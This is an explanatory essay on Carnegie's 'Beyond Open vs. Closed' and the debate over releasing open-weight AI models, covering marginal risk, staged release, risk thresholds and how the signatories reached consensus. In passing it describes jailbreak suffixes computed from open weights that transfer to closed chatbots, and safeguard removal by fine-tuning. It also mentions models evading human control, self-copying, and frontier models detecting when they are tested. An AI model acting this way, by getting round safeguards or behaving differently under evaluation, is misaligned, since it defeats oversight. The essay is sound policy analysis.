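# Carnegie's "Beyond Open vs. Closed" and the search for agreement on open AI models

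## What was the dispute over open AI models about?

On 23 July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a paper on whether AI developers should let anyone download their most capable models. Its eighteen signatories came from AI companies, universities and civil society groups, and held a wide range of views on the question. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) argued that the fight between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps was receding, and they listed seven points of emerging consensus and seventeen unresolved questions. That fight ran through 2023 and the first months of 2024.

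### What a download gives you

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many purposes, such as writing text, making images or generating code. Training produces a huge set of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and some fairly simple code to run them has a working copy of the model.

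In 2023 OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-4 private and let customers use the model only through its service, which made GPT-4 a closed model. Llama 2 was an open-weight model because Meta let people download its weights, starting in July of that year. Meta called it "open source", though the licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade using the model's outputs to train other language models. The dispute was about whether weights were publicly available, whatever the licence said. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set licences aside in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* because breaching a contract would not deter someone planning serious harm.

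With the weights on your own machine, you can run the model privately, so a hospital or a bank can use it on confidential records without sending them to anyone. You can also fine-tune it, which means changing its behaviour by training it a little further on your own examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model Thai or tax law, but it can also remove the refusals that the developer put in. Some safeguards are even easier to remove. Seger and colleagues report that deleting one line of code disabled the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in 2022. You can also keep your copy permanently, whatever the developer later decides.

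Running a trained model costs little compared with training it. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model, while running it on a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents.

The customer of a closed service depends on the developer for all of these things. But OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its service, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of closed models too. Unlike the developer of an open model, a company running a service can inspect the fine-tuning data and cut the customer off.

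### The case for openness

Advocates of open release started from the cost of building these models. Training a frontier model cost $10 million to $100 million in computing at the time, and forecasts ran into the billions. Few organisations can afford that, and if they also keep the weights private, they decide what everyone else may build, who may inspect the models, and which topics the models cover. Publishing the weights lets others make those decisions. Advocates therefore argued that developers should publish, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show what harm it does.

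The case for open release was fairly strong on innovation. Outside developers could adapt an open-weight model to uses and languages that its maker had ignored, even with data they were not free to share. Seger and colleagues, who were more cautious about open release, agreed that this kind of progress benefits most from it. Kapoor and colleagues, who were less cautious, added the caveat that a company that gives its model away doesn't see how people use it, so it loses the feedback that helps closed developers improve theirs.

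Open models' effect on competition was more mixed. A start-up that downloads Llama 2 avoids the cost of training it, which Kapoor and colleagues estimated at around $6 million for the whole model family, but it still has to get chips and computing from the same few suppliers as everyone else. Seger and colleagues also noted that releasing a model can entrench the company that made it, since the company can add outsiders' improvements to its own products and hire people who already know its tools.

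The dispute was also about outside scrutiny. Some researchers need access to a model's internals to study how it works. Others need the same model to remain available so they can repeat experiments, and closed developers regularly retired theirs. Seger and colleagues answered that companies could give vetted researchers deep access without publishing anything, but acknowledged that the company would then choose its own examiners and shape what they could ask. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that much research also needs the training data, which can't be learned from the weights alone.

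The last argument was about power. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI explained the company's release of Stable Diffusion by saying, "We trust people, and we trust the community." Seger and colleagues thought this conflated several things. Open release lets more people take part in developing AI, but they are a fairly homogeneous group of skilled programmers, and the general public gains little say over how the technology is governed.

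### The case for restriction

Seger and colleagues, most of them from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, and from universities, gave the fullest version of the opposing case. It goes roughly like this:

1. Some models likely to appear in the near future could help people do extreme harm, for instance by building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure.
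2. Anyone with the weights can strip out the safeguards, and the developer has no way to see it happen.
3. Nobody can recall a model once it is public.
4. For models like these, publication will probably help attackers more than defenders.
5. Other ways of sharing a model offer many of the same benefits with less risk.

Therefore developers should not publish the weights of such models, at least not at first.

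The second and third premises were hardly in dispute, and Kapoor and colleagues accept both. Meta had unintentionally provided an example in early 2023, when it offered the first LLaMA model to researchers case by case and the weights leaked within about a week.

The fourth premise runs counter to experience with ordinary software. When a programmer publishes source code, attackers can search it for flaws, but so can everyone else, and an automatic update usually fixes a flaw completely. Seger and colleagues borrowed an analysis by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and whether the fixes will spread. AI models do worse on the last two. Developers often don't know why a model misbehaves, so their repairs are partial. Users also have less reason to install a safety patch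 for a model, because it often takes away something they could do before, whereas a software patch protects them. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative.

One experiment shows how hard it was to weigh the risks of open models against their benefits. In 2023 researchers used the weights of two open models to compute strings of characters that, when added to a request, made the models comply with harmful instructions. The same strings worked on GPT-4 and on Google's and Anthropic's chatbots, all of which were closed. Seger and colleagues took this as evidence that opening one model exposes others. Kapoor and colleagues listed the same study among useful research that open models had made possible. Both readings seem right, since whether open weights help or harm here depends on whether defenders or attackers find such a flaw first.

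The argument depends most on its first premise, which was a forecast. Seger and colleagues said explicitly that open release had been beneficial so far and that they were not calling any existing model too dangerous. Their evidence suggested that the danger was growing. For example, after testing with biosecurity experts, Anthropic had reported that models without safeguards could speed up the misuse of biology. It said the effect was probably small in 2023 but might become serious in two to three years.

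Some people also worried that humans might eventually lose control of AI systems. A model that could acquire money and computing power, or copy itself without permission, would be very hard to contain if its weights were on thousands of private machines. Seger and colleagues mention such abilities briefly and call them more speculative. Kapoor and colleagues leave AI takeover out of their analysis.

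### Riskier than what?

Supporters of openness mainly replied that the warnings lacked a baseline. In October 2023, researchers at MIT reported that open language models could help a malicious user find information relevant to making pandemic pathogens, and they urged policymakers to prevent the spread of model weights. They had not checked how much of this information the user could find with a search engine. RAND, a research institute, and OpenAI then ran studies that made this comparison. People with a language model did not do significantly better than people with only the internet in either study. In a post introducing their paper, Kapoor and colleagues call the MIT study a cautionary tale.

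They proposed assessing marginal risk instead, meaning the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. Their method has six steps, in which the analyst identifies the threat and who is behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions. They then checked one earlier study of each of seven kinds of misuse against these steps. Six were incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' analysis of cyberattacks.

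This result is easy to overinterpret, because the sample included only one study per threat and most of the studies had set out to do something else. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study may still be correct, though it doesn't demonstrate added risk on its own. When they applied the method directly to two cases, they judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, assuming that defenders would keep the better tools. For fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable added risk, no good defence, and existing victims. Both judgments apply to the models of February 2024, and they warned that low added risk at that date did not rule out danger later.

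The two papers contradict each other less than the camps' rhetoric would suggest, because one side mostly made claims about future models while the other mostly asked for evidence about existing ones. They disagreed about what to do in the meantime. If release is irreversible, waiting for proof of harm means acting too late. But if predictions about future models are enough to justify restriction, no evidence about existing models can rebut them, and the benefits of openness are lost.

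### How it became a policy fight

Governments had to choose a policy. Seger and colleagues wanted them to enforce risk assessments before release, through liability, licensing or fines. Kapoor and colleagues warned that some such rules would come close to banning open release in practice, because developers cannot control how others use the weights once they are published. Each side also had grounds to suspect the other's motives. Companies selling access to closed models stood to gain from rules against free ones, and the label "open" was good publicity for Meta.

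In the United States the question reached the White House. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), has a section on "dual-use" foundation models with widely available weights. The definition covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Biden did not restrict the release of weights. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report back with recommendations. (The order is no longer in force: AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents,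 lists it as defunct.)

The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, which requested comments on 21 February 2024 with a deadline of 27 March. In the body of their paper, Bateman and colleagues attribute the request to a different Commerce agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) contains more than fifty questions. Many concern the points in dispute, including how the risks of open models compare with those of closed models and other software, how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and whether anyone can regain control of weights after their release. In its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, NTIA counted 332 comments and found too little evidence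 of marginal risk to justify restrictions at that time. The 270 days ran out on 26 July 2024, three days after the Carnegie paper came out.

### Signs of easing

Bateman and colleagues thought the mood had already begun to change. They describe many of the comments to the government as nuanced and say a growing number of major labs had begun to release some models openly while keeping others closed. They don't name the labs, but Google appears to be one. In a survey from February 2023, Google and its sister company DeepMind appeared most often among closed systems, and a year later NTIA listed Google among the companies with large, publicly available models.

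That survey belongs to a body of work that treats release as a range of options, another change the signatories welcomed. Solaiman (2023) sorted five years of AI systems into six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Google's Imagen |
| Staged | More access over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
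| Hosted | A simple interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Access for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Each level further down the table lets outsiders examine a system more thoroughly and gives the developer less control over misuse. Because there are six levels, two people who disagree about allowing downloads can still agree on staged release, or on special access for auditors. OpenAI had tried staged release in 2019. It published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, watched for misuse, and found no evidence of it in that time. Seger and colleagues reproduce Solaiman's scale and recommend several of its middle levels.

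Kapoor and colleagues also knew about the scale, but they kept a simple division between open and closed for a good reason. A developer can move a model back and forth between hosted and API access, but a model stays downloadable once it has been made so. Stability AI planned to release Stable Diffusion in stages, beginning with a version on its own servers, but the weights leaked twelve days later.

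## What did the signatories agree on, and what did they leave open?

Most of the seven points consist of a claim followed by a qualification that weighs against it. Bateman and colleagues don't say which camp each part favors, but this is usually clear from the arguments made in 2023.

| Point | Claim | Concedes to | Qualification | Concedes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open and closed models both have legitimate roles | Openness | Some models, mainly future ones, may warrant restriction | Restriction |
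| 2 | Openness is a range, and releasing weights can be an important part of it | Openness | Weights are not always necessary for the benefits of openness, or enough to deliver them | Restriction |
| 3 | Releasing weights tends to enlarge a model's good and bad effects | Both | Real cases can differ, and other design choices may matter as much or more | Openness |
| 4 | Release decisions should depend on marginal risk and marginal benefit | Openness | More capable models need more rigorous testing and monitoring | Restriction |
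| 5 | No compelling evidence shows that a major company released an open model it clearly shouldn't have | Openness | The judgment is tentative, because it is still unclear how to assess a model's overall impact | Restriction |
| 6 | Release decisions are value judgments | Both | Decision-makers must reason well, be consistent, look beyond profit and explain themselves | Critics of companies on either side |
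| 7 | Open models are not the same as open-source software | Restriction | The two share tools and values | Openness |

### Publish most models, restrict a few

The signatories judged that the great majority of foundation models released so far had done no known harm greater than their apparent benefits. They also accepted that the available safeguards could be inadequate for a model with dangerous enough capabilities, and that this might already be true of a few existing models, though they named none. They saw the remaining question as where to draw the line in specific cases, which point 1 doesn't settle.

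Under point 2, openness covers the way a developer makes its decisions as well as the components in Solaiman's scale. The paper gives two imaginary cases. One developer publishes weights under a generous licence, but the model is weak outside English and poorly documented. The other, a non-profit with transparent governance, keeps its weights closed but gives users in low-income countries extensive free support. Each is open in some ways and not in others, so the signatories want developers to be clear about what their openness is for. This broad view of openness helps the case for restriction more than it may appear to, because it leaves room for the vetted research access that Seger and colleagues had proposed.

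The harms the signatories list under point 3 include both misuse and AI systems acting in ways nobody intended. The signatories warn against inferring a model's effects from its release method. For example, a closed model loses much of the safety advantage of being closed if its developer barely monitors its use, and an open model doesn't broaden access if it costs too much to run.

### Two extra attacks, or seven?

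Point 4 makes marginal risk the test for release, considered alongside marginal benefit. Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out some kind of attack. Without AI, 5 would succeed. With the models already available, 10 would, and if a developer published the weights of a new model, 12 would.

| Baseline | Successes at baseline | Successes after release | Added harm |
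|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Existing models | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| The new model, offered only through a monitored service | 11 | 12 | 1 |

The last row shows what publishing a model's weights adds beyond a more limited release of the same model. It follows a suggestion by Kapoor and colleagues, who note that the baseline can be hypothetical.

None of these answers is wrong. The developer can prevent only 2 attacks by holding the model back, and it seems unfair to blame it for the 5 that earlier models added. But a government that wants to know whether AI has made the world too dangerous needs to count all 7. Bateman and colleagues mention search engine results as one possible baseline among others and leave the choice to further research.

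The choice of baseline matters most over a series of releases. Suppose every developer follows the rule that a new model may add at most 5 successful attacks. Compared with existing models, the new one raises the number from 10 to 12 and passes. The next one adds another 2 and also passes. After ten such releases, 30 attacks succeed, six times as many as without AI, although every release passed. Compared with a world without AI, the first release would already have failed, because 12 is 7 more than the 5 that succeed without AI. If each release raises the number by a fifth instead of by 2, ten releases take it from 10 to about 62.

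*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth and rejects judging an open-weight release against the previous one. Under question 1, Bateman and colleagues thought each new open release might matter less as open models multiplied, and they recommended watching the whole ecosystem, but they didn't connect this to the choice of baseline.

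Most mature safety-critical industries use a stable baseline, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), but AI companies often don't. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found at least six companies whose safety policies refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* adds that developers don't consistently specify their baseline.

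Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a decision of this type. The company published two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It tested them fairly thoroughly, including versions it had trained to comply with harmful requests. This looks reasonable as a judgment about one release, but the next developer can make the same argument and count Inkling among the existing models.

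In practice, developers don't have these numbers, and the availability of a similar model is a weaker argument for release than it sounds. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know which existing model would help them, may find it hard to switch, or may do more with two models together than with either alone. Accidents such as bad health advice also increase as more people use carelessly built models, regardless of what other models are available.

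Percentages can also mislead. An increase from 1 success to 2 is 100%, but it adds half as much harm as an increase from 10 to 12, which is 20%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms.

### No clear mistakes so far

Point 5 covers only major companies, and only models they *clearly* shouldn't have released. Kapoor and colleagues had already found that open image models were adding to the harm from fake sexual images. That is compatible with point 5, because a model can hurt people without being one its maker clearly should have withheld. The signatories also call small models, especially those built to do harm, a "known but neglected problem". They admit that methods for judging overall impact are immature, so the lack of evidence against past releases is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

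According to point 6, two careful people can reach different decisions from the same evidence because they tolerate different amounts of risk. The signatories therefore set requirements for how a company decides, and a company that reasons carefully, weighs society's interests and publishes its reasons can meet them whether or not it releases the weights. This would still have been a change in 2024, when a few for-profit companies made most of the important release decisions on largely private grounds.

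Under point 7, supporters of open models can't simply cite the good record of open-source software, as they often do. An open-source software licence must permit nearly any use or modification, and anyone can read the code to work out what the program does. Many open models have more restrictive licences, and even with the weights and full documentation, experts can't yet analyse a model as completely as they can analyse code. Supporters can still use part of the analogy, since developers build models with open-source tools and often appeal to open-source values.

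### Precautionary friction

For risky models, the signatories recommend "precautionary friction", which means slowing a release until people understand its risks better. One way to do this is staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2. Another is structured access, in which the developer lets outsiders use a model in limited ways for a set purpose, such as safety testing.

In point 1, the signatories recommend friction for models whose dangers could outpace the safeguards and benefits. In point 5, they recommend it "in many cases" before anyone publishes the weights of frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. A model could therefore be delayed under point 5 just for being new and powerful, even if nobody has shown it to be dangerous. The signatories concede that the frontier is a "fuzzy and contentious line". They don't say who should impose the friction or what evidence should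 end it.

The Chinese company Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, Z.AI then offered wider access through a service, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, some of whom work at Z.AI. The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers publish green models, suspend the release of red ones, and use staged release or structured access for the yellow ones in between.

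Thinking Machines also sees the delay as a way to let defenders with early access find and patch weaknesses in their systems before attackers get the same model. But the company acknowledges that it hasn't worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, explicitly opposes precautionary friction. Like Kapoor and colleagues, it warns that safety rules can burden open developers most. It adds that keeping the best open models behind the best closed ones, because of risks that nobody has established with confidence, would leave everyone dependent on a few firms.

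The commentary treats friction as an enforced gap between open and closed models, which is harsher than what the signatories describe. They meant steps that build confidence before a developer considers full release. Still, friction with no stated end could become such a gap. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a delay of several months would be a large share of that lag.

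### The seventeen questions

The signatories grouped their questions under five headings. They didn't pair questions with points, but each question limits at least one of the points.

| Heading | Question, in brief | Point it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | 1. How much does releasing weights matter? | 3 |
| | 2. Should people agree on one list of benefits and harms? | 4 |
| | 3. How can complex, indirect effects get more attention? | 4 |
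| | 4. How can governance cope with rapid change in the industry? | 1 |
| Better data | 5. Which evaluations does the field need, and why? | 4 |
| | 6. What will better evaluations accomplish? | 4, 5 |
| | 7. How good is monitoring after release? | 3 |
| | 8. What should governments do in evaluation? | 5 |
| Tripwires and risk tolerance | 9. How well do early risk thresholds work? | 1, 6 |
| | 10. What form should thresholds take? | 1 |
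| | 11. What other safeguards could people use? | 1 |
| Domestic governance | 12. How should firms and government divide responsibility? | 6 |
| | 13. Which parts of the governance patchwork need work? | 6 |
| | 14. How can both expertise and public participation grow? | 6 |
| Global developments | 15. What should countries govern together? | 1 |
| | 16. How can they overcome rivalry and deadlock? | 1 |
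| | 17. How should richer countries engage with the Global South? | 2 |

Only point 7, which is largely a matter of definition, has no question against it.

### Can tests and thresholds settle it?

Under point 4, developers should base decisions on quantities that someone has to measure, and question 6 is about how far better evaluations could provide those measurements. Some weaknesses in today's tests look fixable, since companies can hire the experts they lack and standard measures for many harms may emerge in time. But no test before release can cover every later use of a general-purpose model.

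People also disagree about what a perfect test would settle. Some hope it would show how close a model is to a danger zone. Others expect people to keep disputing where the danger zone is, leaving governments to rely on rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle. That principle calls for acting against a possible great harm before anyone has fully established its cause.

The sceptics have the stronger argument. In the invented example, perfect tests would produce the numbers 5, 10 and 12, but people would still have to decide which baseline to use and whether the model's benefits justify 7 more successful attacks. The signatories also worry that interested parties could exploit the flaws in evaluations to delay decisions, as happened with tobacco and greenhouse gases.

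Testing relevant to open models has improved since 2024. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it fine-tuned versions for harmful use and reported that they stayed below its high-capability thresholds. Tse and colleagues recommend such worst-case tests for open-weight releases. They also report that frontier models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which makes good results harder to trust.

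Question 9 is about risk thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a company promises to strengthen safeguards or halt. Companies would use them to draw the line that point 1 leaves undefined. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish their thresholds. The signatories thought thresholds had already raised the status of safety testing inside the labs and given legislators something to cite. They also found thresholds abstract, and it was unclear how a company would enforce one against its own commercial interest.

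The thresholds have since affected some developers' behaviour. *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. But the companies have said little about how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives almost all of them less than 10% for defining their risk tolerance. Meta scores highest, at 22%.

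When Williams and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies in October 2025, both policies allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival. An open model with weak safeguards could conceivably trigger these clauses, and its release would then make closed models riskier too.

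### Who should decide, and where?

Point 6 describes how a responsible decision-maker behaves without identifying the decision-maker, and that is the subject of question 12. Companies know the technology and can act quickly, but competition pushes them towards short-sighted choices. Governments have a public mission but can be slow, clumsy and open to capture by special interests. The signatories suggest mixing the two:

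- Companies and civil society groups could set up independent foundations to make some decisions, such as setting the standard for release.
- Governments could encourage or require companies to buy large amounts of insurance, so that insurers would have a reason to police risky behaviour.
- Litigation funds could pursue people who misuse models in breach of their licences.
- Protected channels could let employees report dangerous practices.

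These are sketches, and some fit open models badly. A litigation fund has to find the person who broke the licence, which is hard when the developer can't see who is using the weights. An insurer has to price the risk, but no company in the 2025 assessment stated its risk tolerance in terms of both severity and probability.

There is more agreement on requiring companies to show how they decide whether to release a model. AI Frontiers' commentary, though hostile to precaution, accepts that governments could, if necessary, require companies to get outside evaluations before release and document their decision. That would turn part of point 6 into law without giving the government a veto.

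Question 15 concerns the same problem at the international level. A country can restrict its own developers, but this achieves little if a developer elsewhere publishes a comparable model. The signatories describe arrangements ranging from ambitious institutions, with powers like those around the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to continued sharing of scientific assessments and occasional joint projects. In between, the major powers might agree on a few strict rules against losing control of AI, perhaps enforced through the AI chips themselves. The signatories would probably leave bias, fairness and misinformation to national governments, because values and local conditions differ.

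The signatories thought the case for international rules was clearest for catastrophic risks, but expected geopolitics to slow progress. A narrow agreement on loss of control might also leave the dispute about open models largely unresolved. Tse and colleagues exclude loss of control from their list of open-weight risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

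## How was the agreement reached, and what does it prove?

Carnegie held the meeting in late April 2024 at the Bellagio Center, a conference venue in Italy owned by the Rockefeller Foundation. Bateman and colleagues describe the procedure in one sentence: several days of "intensive, structured discussions" led to the paper, which the attendees co-signed. Carnegie published it about three months later.

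"Beyond Open vs. Closed" doesn't say how Carnegie chose whom to invite, who wrote the draft, whether the group voted on individual points, what it dropped, or whether anyone declined to sign. These gaps matter because much of the evidence for a consensus is that these particular people signed the paper.

### What probably happened at Bellagio

In mid-2024 the Rockefeller Foundation told applicants that a meeting at the venue could last five days, three of them working days, and include at most 21 or 22 people, counting staff and security. If the same rules applied to Carnegie and all eighteen signatories attended, there was room for only three or four others, some of whom were probably there to run the event. In that case, a large group of dissenters can't have attended and then refused to sign. If dissenters are missing from the list, it's more likely because they weren't invited.

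Three working days is short for a text this broad. At eight hours a day, the seven points and seventeen questions would get an average of one hour each, or a little over three minutes per person. In that time the group could find out whether anyone objected to a sentence, but could hardly learn what each person would do about a particular model.

At least one passage of "Beyond Open vs. Closed" must have been written after the April meeting, since it discusses the companies' May pledge on risk thresholds. Carnegie also thanks three people outside the group for feedback. Outsiders can't tell how much of the text dates from April.

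The organisers may also have felt some pressure to produce a joint text. In its general advice to applicants, the Rockefeller Foundation asks for signs that a meeting's results are "in demand" among the people who would need to adopt them. That's a sensible request from a charity, but it's easier to meet with a list of agreed points than with a record of an argument.

Carnegie had used a different format five months earlier, when it and RAND hosted a meeting on foundation models on 10–12 November 2023, with sessions on cybersecurity, legal liability, international governance and other subjects. Menaster (2024) was the sole author of the resulting report, *Foundation Model Convening*, which summarized perspectives from industry, universities and think tanks. A single author can report disagreements without asking participants to endorse the report, whereas eighteen signatories must each find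 every sentence acceptable. The Bellagio format therefore gives better evidence that named people accept the text. However, it records disagreements only in the seventeen questions, which attribute views to "some" and "others", so readers can't tell which signatories hold which view.

### Who signed

| Group | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie | 4 | Jon Bateman, Dan Baer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Matt Sheehan |
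| Large AI developers | 3 | Deep Ganguli (Anthropic), Nicklas Berild Lundblad (Google DeepMind), Polina Zvyagina (Meta) |
| Organisations built around open models | 2 | Irene Solaiman (Hugging Face), Aviya Skowron (EleutherAI) |
| Universities | 4 | Peter Henderson (Princeton), Larry Lessig (Harvard), Janet Napolitano (Berkeley), Helen Toner (Georgetown) |
| Other non-profits | 4 | Stephanie A. Bell (Partnership on AI), Brodi Kotila (RAND), Deborah Raji (Mozilla Foundation), Elizabeth Seger (Demos) |
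| Consulting | 1 | Glenn O. Brown |

The list includes people from both sides of the 2023 dispute. Seger was the lead author of the fullest case for restriction, and Henderson and Skowron were among Kapoor's co-authors on the other side. Of the companies represented, Meta published model weights and Anthropic didn't.

Nobody from OpenAI signed, although it made the best-known closed models. OpenAI may have had some input, since Carnegie thanks a Jason Kwon for feedback without giving an affiliation, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer has that name. No Chinese developer signed either, though Sheehan studies Chinese AI, and all the organisations in the table are American or British. Judging by their biographies, the signatories also include no campaigner for halting frontier AI and no founder of a start-up that depends on open models. I expect these two groups would find the text hardest to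 accept.

### From eighteen signatures to two camps

Bateman and colleagues conclude that different camps "have begun to converge". The signatures alone can't establish this, since eighteen people can agree without other people in their camps changing their views.

People who will spend a week in Italy looking for common ground probably already think there is some. Suppose one person in five on each side is ready to compromise, and the organisers invite only those people. Everyone invited would sign, whatever the other four-fifths think. Nothing suggests that Carnegie deliberately chose participants this way, but readers can't rule it out without knowing how it selected them. Moderates are still worth hearing, because they often end up advising governments.

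Convergence also means a change over time, and Carnegie published no record of what the participants thought when they arrived. Some of them were already close to agreement. Seger's paper had granted that open release had been beneficial so far, and Kapoor's that the risk might grow, so people who worked on either paper could have accepted most of point 1 before the Bellagio meeting. Much of the common ground probably predated the meeting, and the public quarrel had hidden it. Writing it down was still useful, but it doesn't show that the two sides moved towards each other.

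The wording made signing easier because people who disagree about whether to release a particular model could both accept it. In the invented example about baselines, releasing a new model would let 2 more attacks succeed. One signatory could publish it on the grounds that most models should be open, and another could hold it back on the grounds that it belongs to the small group that warrants restriction, without either contradicting what they signed. Nobody who thinks developers should always publish weights, or never, could sincerely sign the text, but it leaves room for a wide range of views in between.

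We also can't infer much about the companies from the signatures. Judging by their job titles, Lundblad and Zvyagina worked on public policy and Ganguli was a research scientist, so it isn't clear that any of them decided which weights their employer released.

Bateman and colleagues acknowledge that the paper represents only its authors' views, that its points do not commit them or their organisations to any action, and that some points may need revising. They call the consensus "emerging" and say its value depends on whether it lasts. Carnegie adds that it takes no institutional positions on public policy.

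These disclaimers answer the complaint about employers fairly well, but they help less with the main conclusion, which is about other people. The eighteen signatories can establish what they believe by signing, but they need outside evidence for what the camps believe. They offer some, such as the labs' mixed release strategies and the nuanced comments to the government, but they don't count anything. The deadline for those comments was a month before the meeting, so someone could have sorted all 332 to see how many accepted both halves of point 1.

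The word "emerging" also makes the claim hard to refute, since anyone can explain a renewed fight by saying the consensus was still emerging. Carnegie also wanted to "help reset" the debate, not only describe it. Encouraging a consensus by announcing one may be a reasonable aim for a think tank, but it doesn't measure opinion well.

### What ratings would have added

The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, is a common way to measure agreement among experts. Panel members privately rate each statement, see an anonymous summary of the group's ratings and reasons, and then rate it again, often over several rounds. The organisers can see how widely opinions varied in each round, who still disagrees, and whether anyone changed their mind.

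In an invented example, 18 people rate a statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The organisers have decided beforehand that the statement passes if at least 75% of the panel rate it 7 or higher.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 18 people give 7 | 14 people give 9, 4 people give 2 |
| Share giving 7 or more | 100% | 78% |
| Average rating | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Lowest rating | 7 | 2 |
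| Passes the 75% rule | Yes | Yes |

Everyone in panel A agrees mildly with the statement. In panel B, most people agree strongly and four reject it, yet the average agreement is higher than in panel A. If the members of each panel are then asked to sign a joint paper, the four might sign anyway because they like the rest of it or don't want to spoil a week's work. Readers would then see eighteen names for either panel. If the four leave instead, readers would see fourteen names and no sign that anyone is missing.

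It also matters who the four are. If they are the panel's only supporters of restriction, the statement has passed with that whole camp against it. A balanced panel prevents this. With nine people from each camp, a statement that needs 14 high ratings to pass must get at least five from each side.

People in a Delphi study may move towards the group's average simply because they have seen it, and this can be mistaken for persuasion. Anonymity protects a company employee who disagrees with the company, but it also means nobody has to defend a rating in public.

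### What happens when opponents argue for two months

Another option is adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) describe it as researchers with clashing views jointly designing studies to test their competing predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports on a version of this that addressed the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

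The institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed. The eleven sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting events, and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

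| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's final estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics', and many participants said the arguments hadn't caused the small shifts that did occur. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well, since each group could summarise the other's case. The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. Answering one of the best they found would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

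The sceptics and the concerned agreed more closely on broader questions. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar odds of AI doing humanity severe harm over the next thousand years (30% and 40%). This pattern is a reason for caution about the broad points from Bellagio.

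This result doesn't refute the Carnegie paper, because people can agree on a policy for different reasons. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and someone who puts it at 0.12% could both want a powerful new model released in stages, the first to avoid disaster and the second to reduce fraud. But they may disagree once tests show that the model doesn't help fraudsters.

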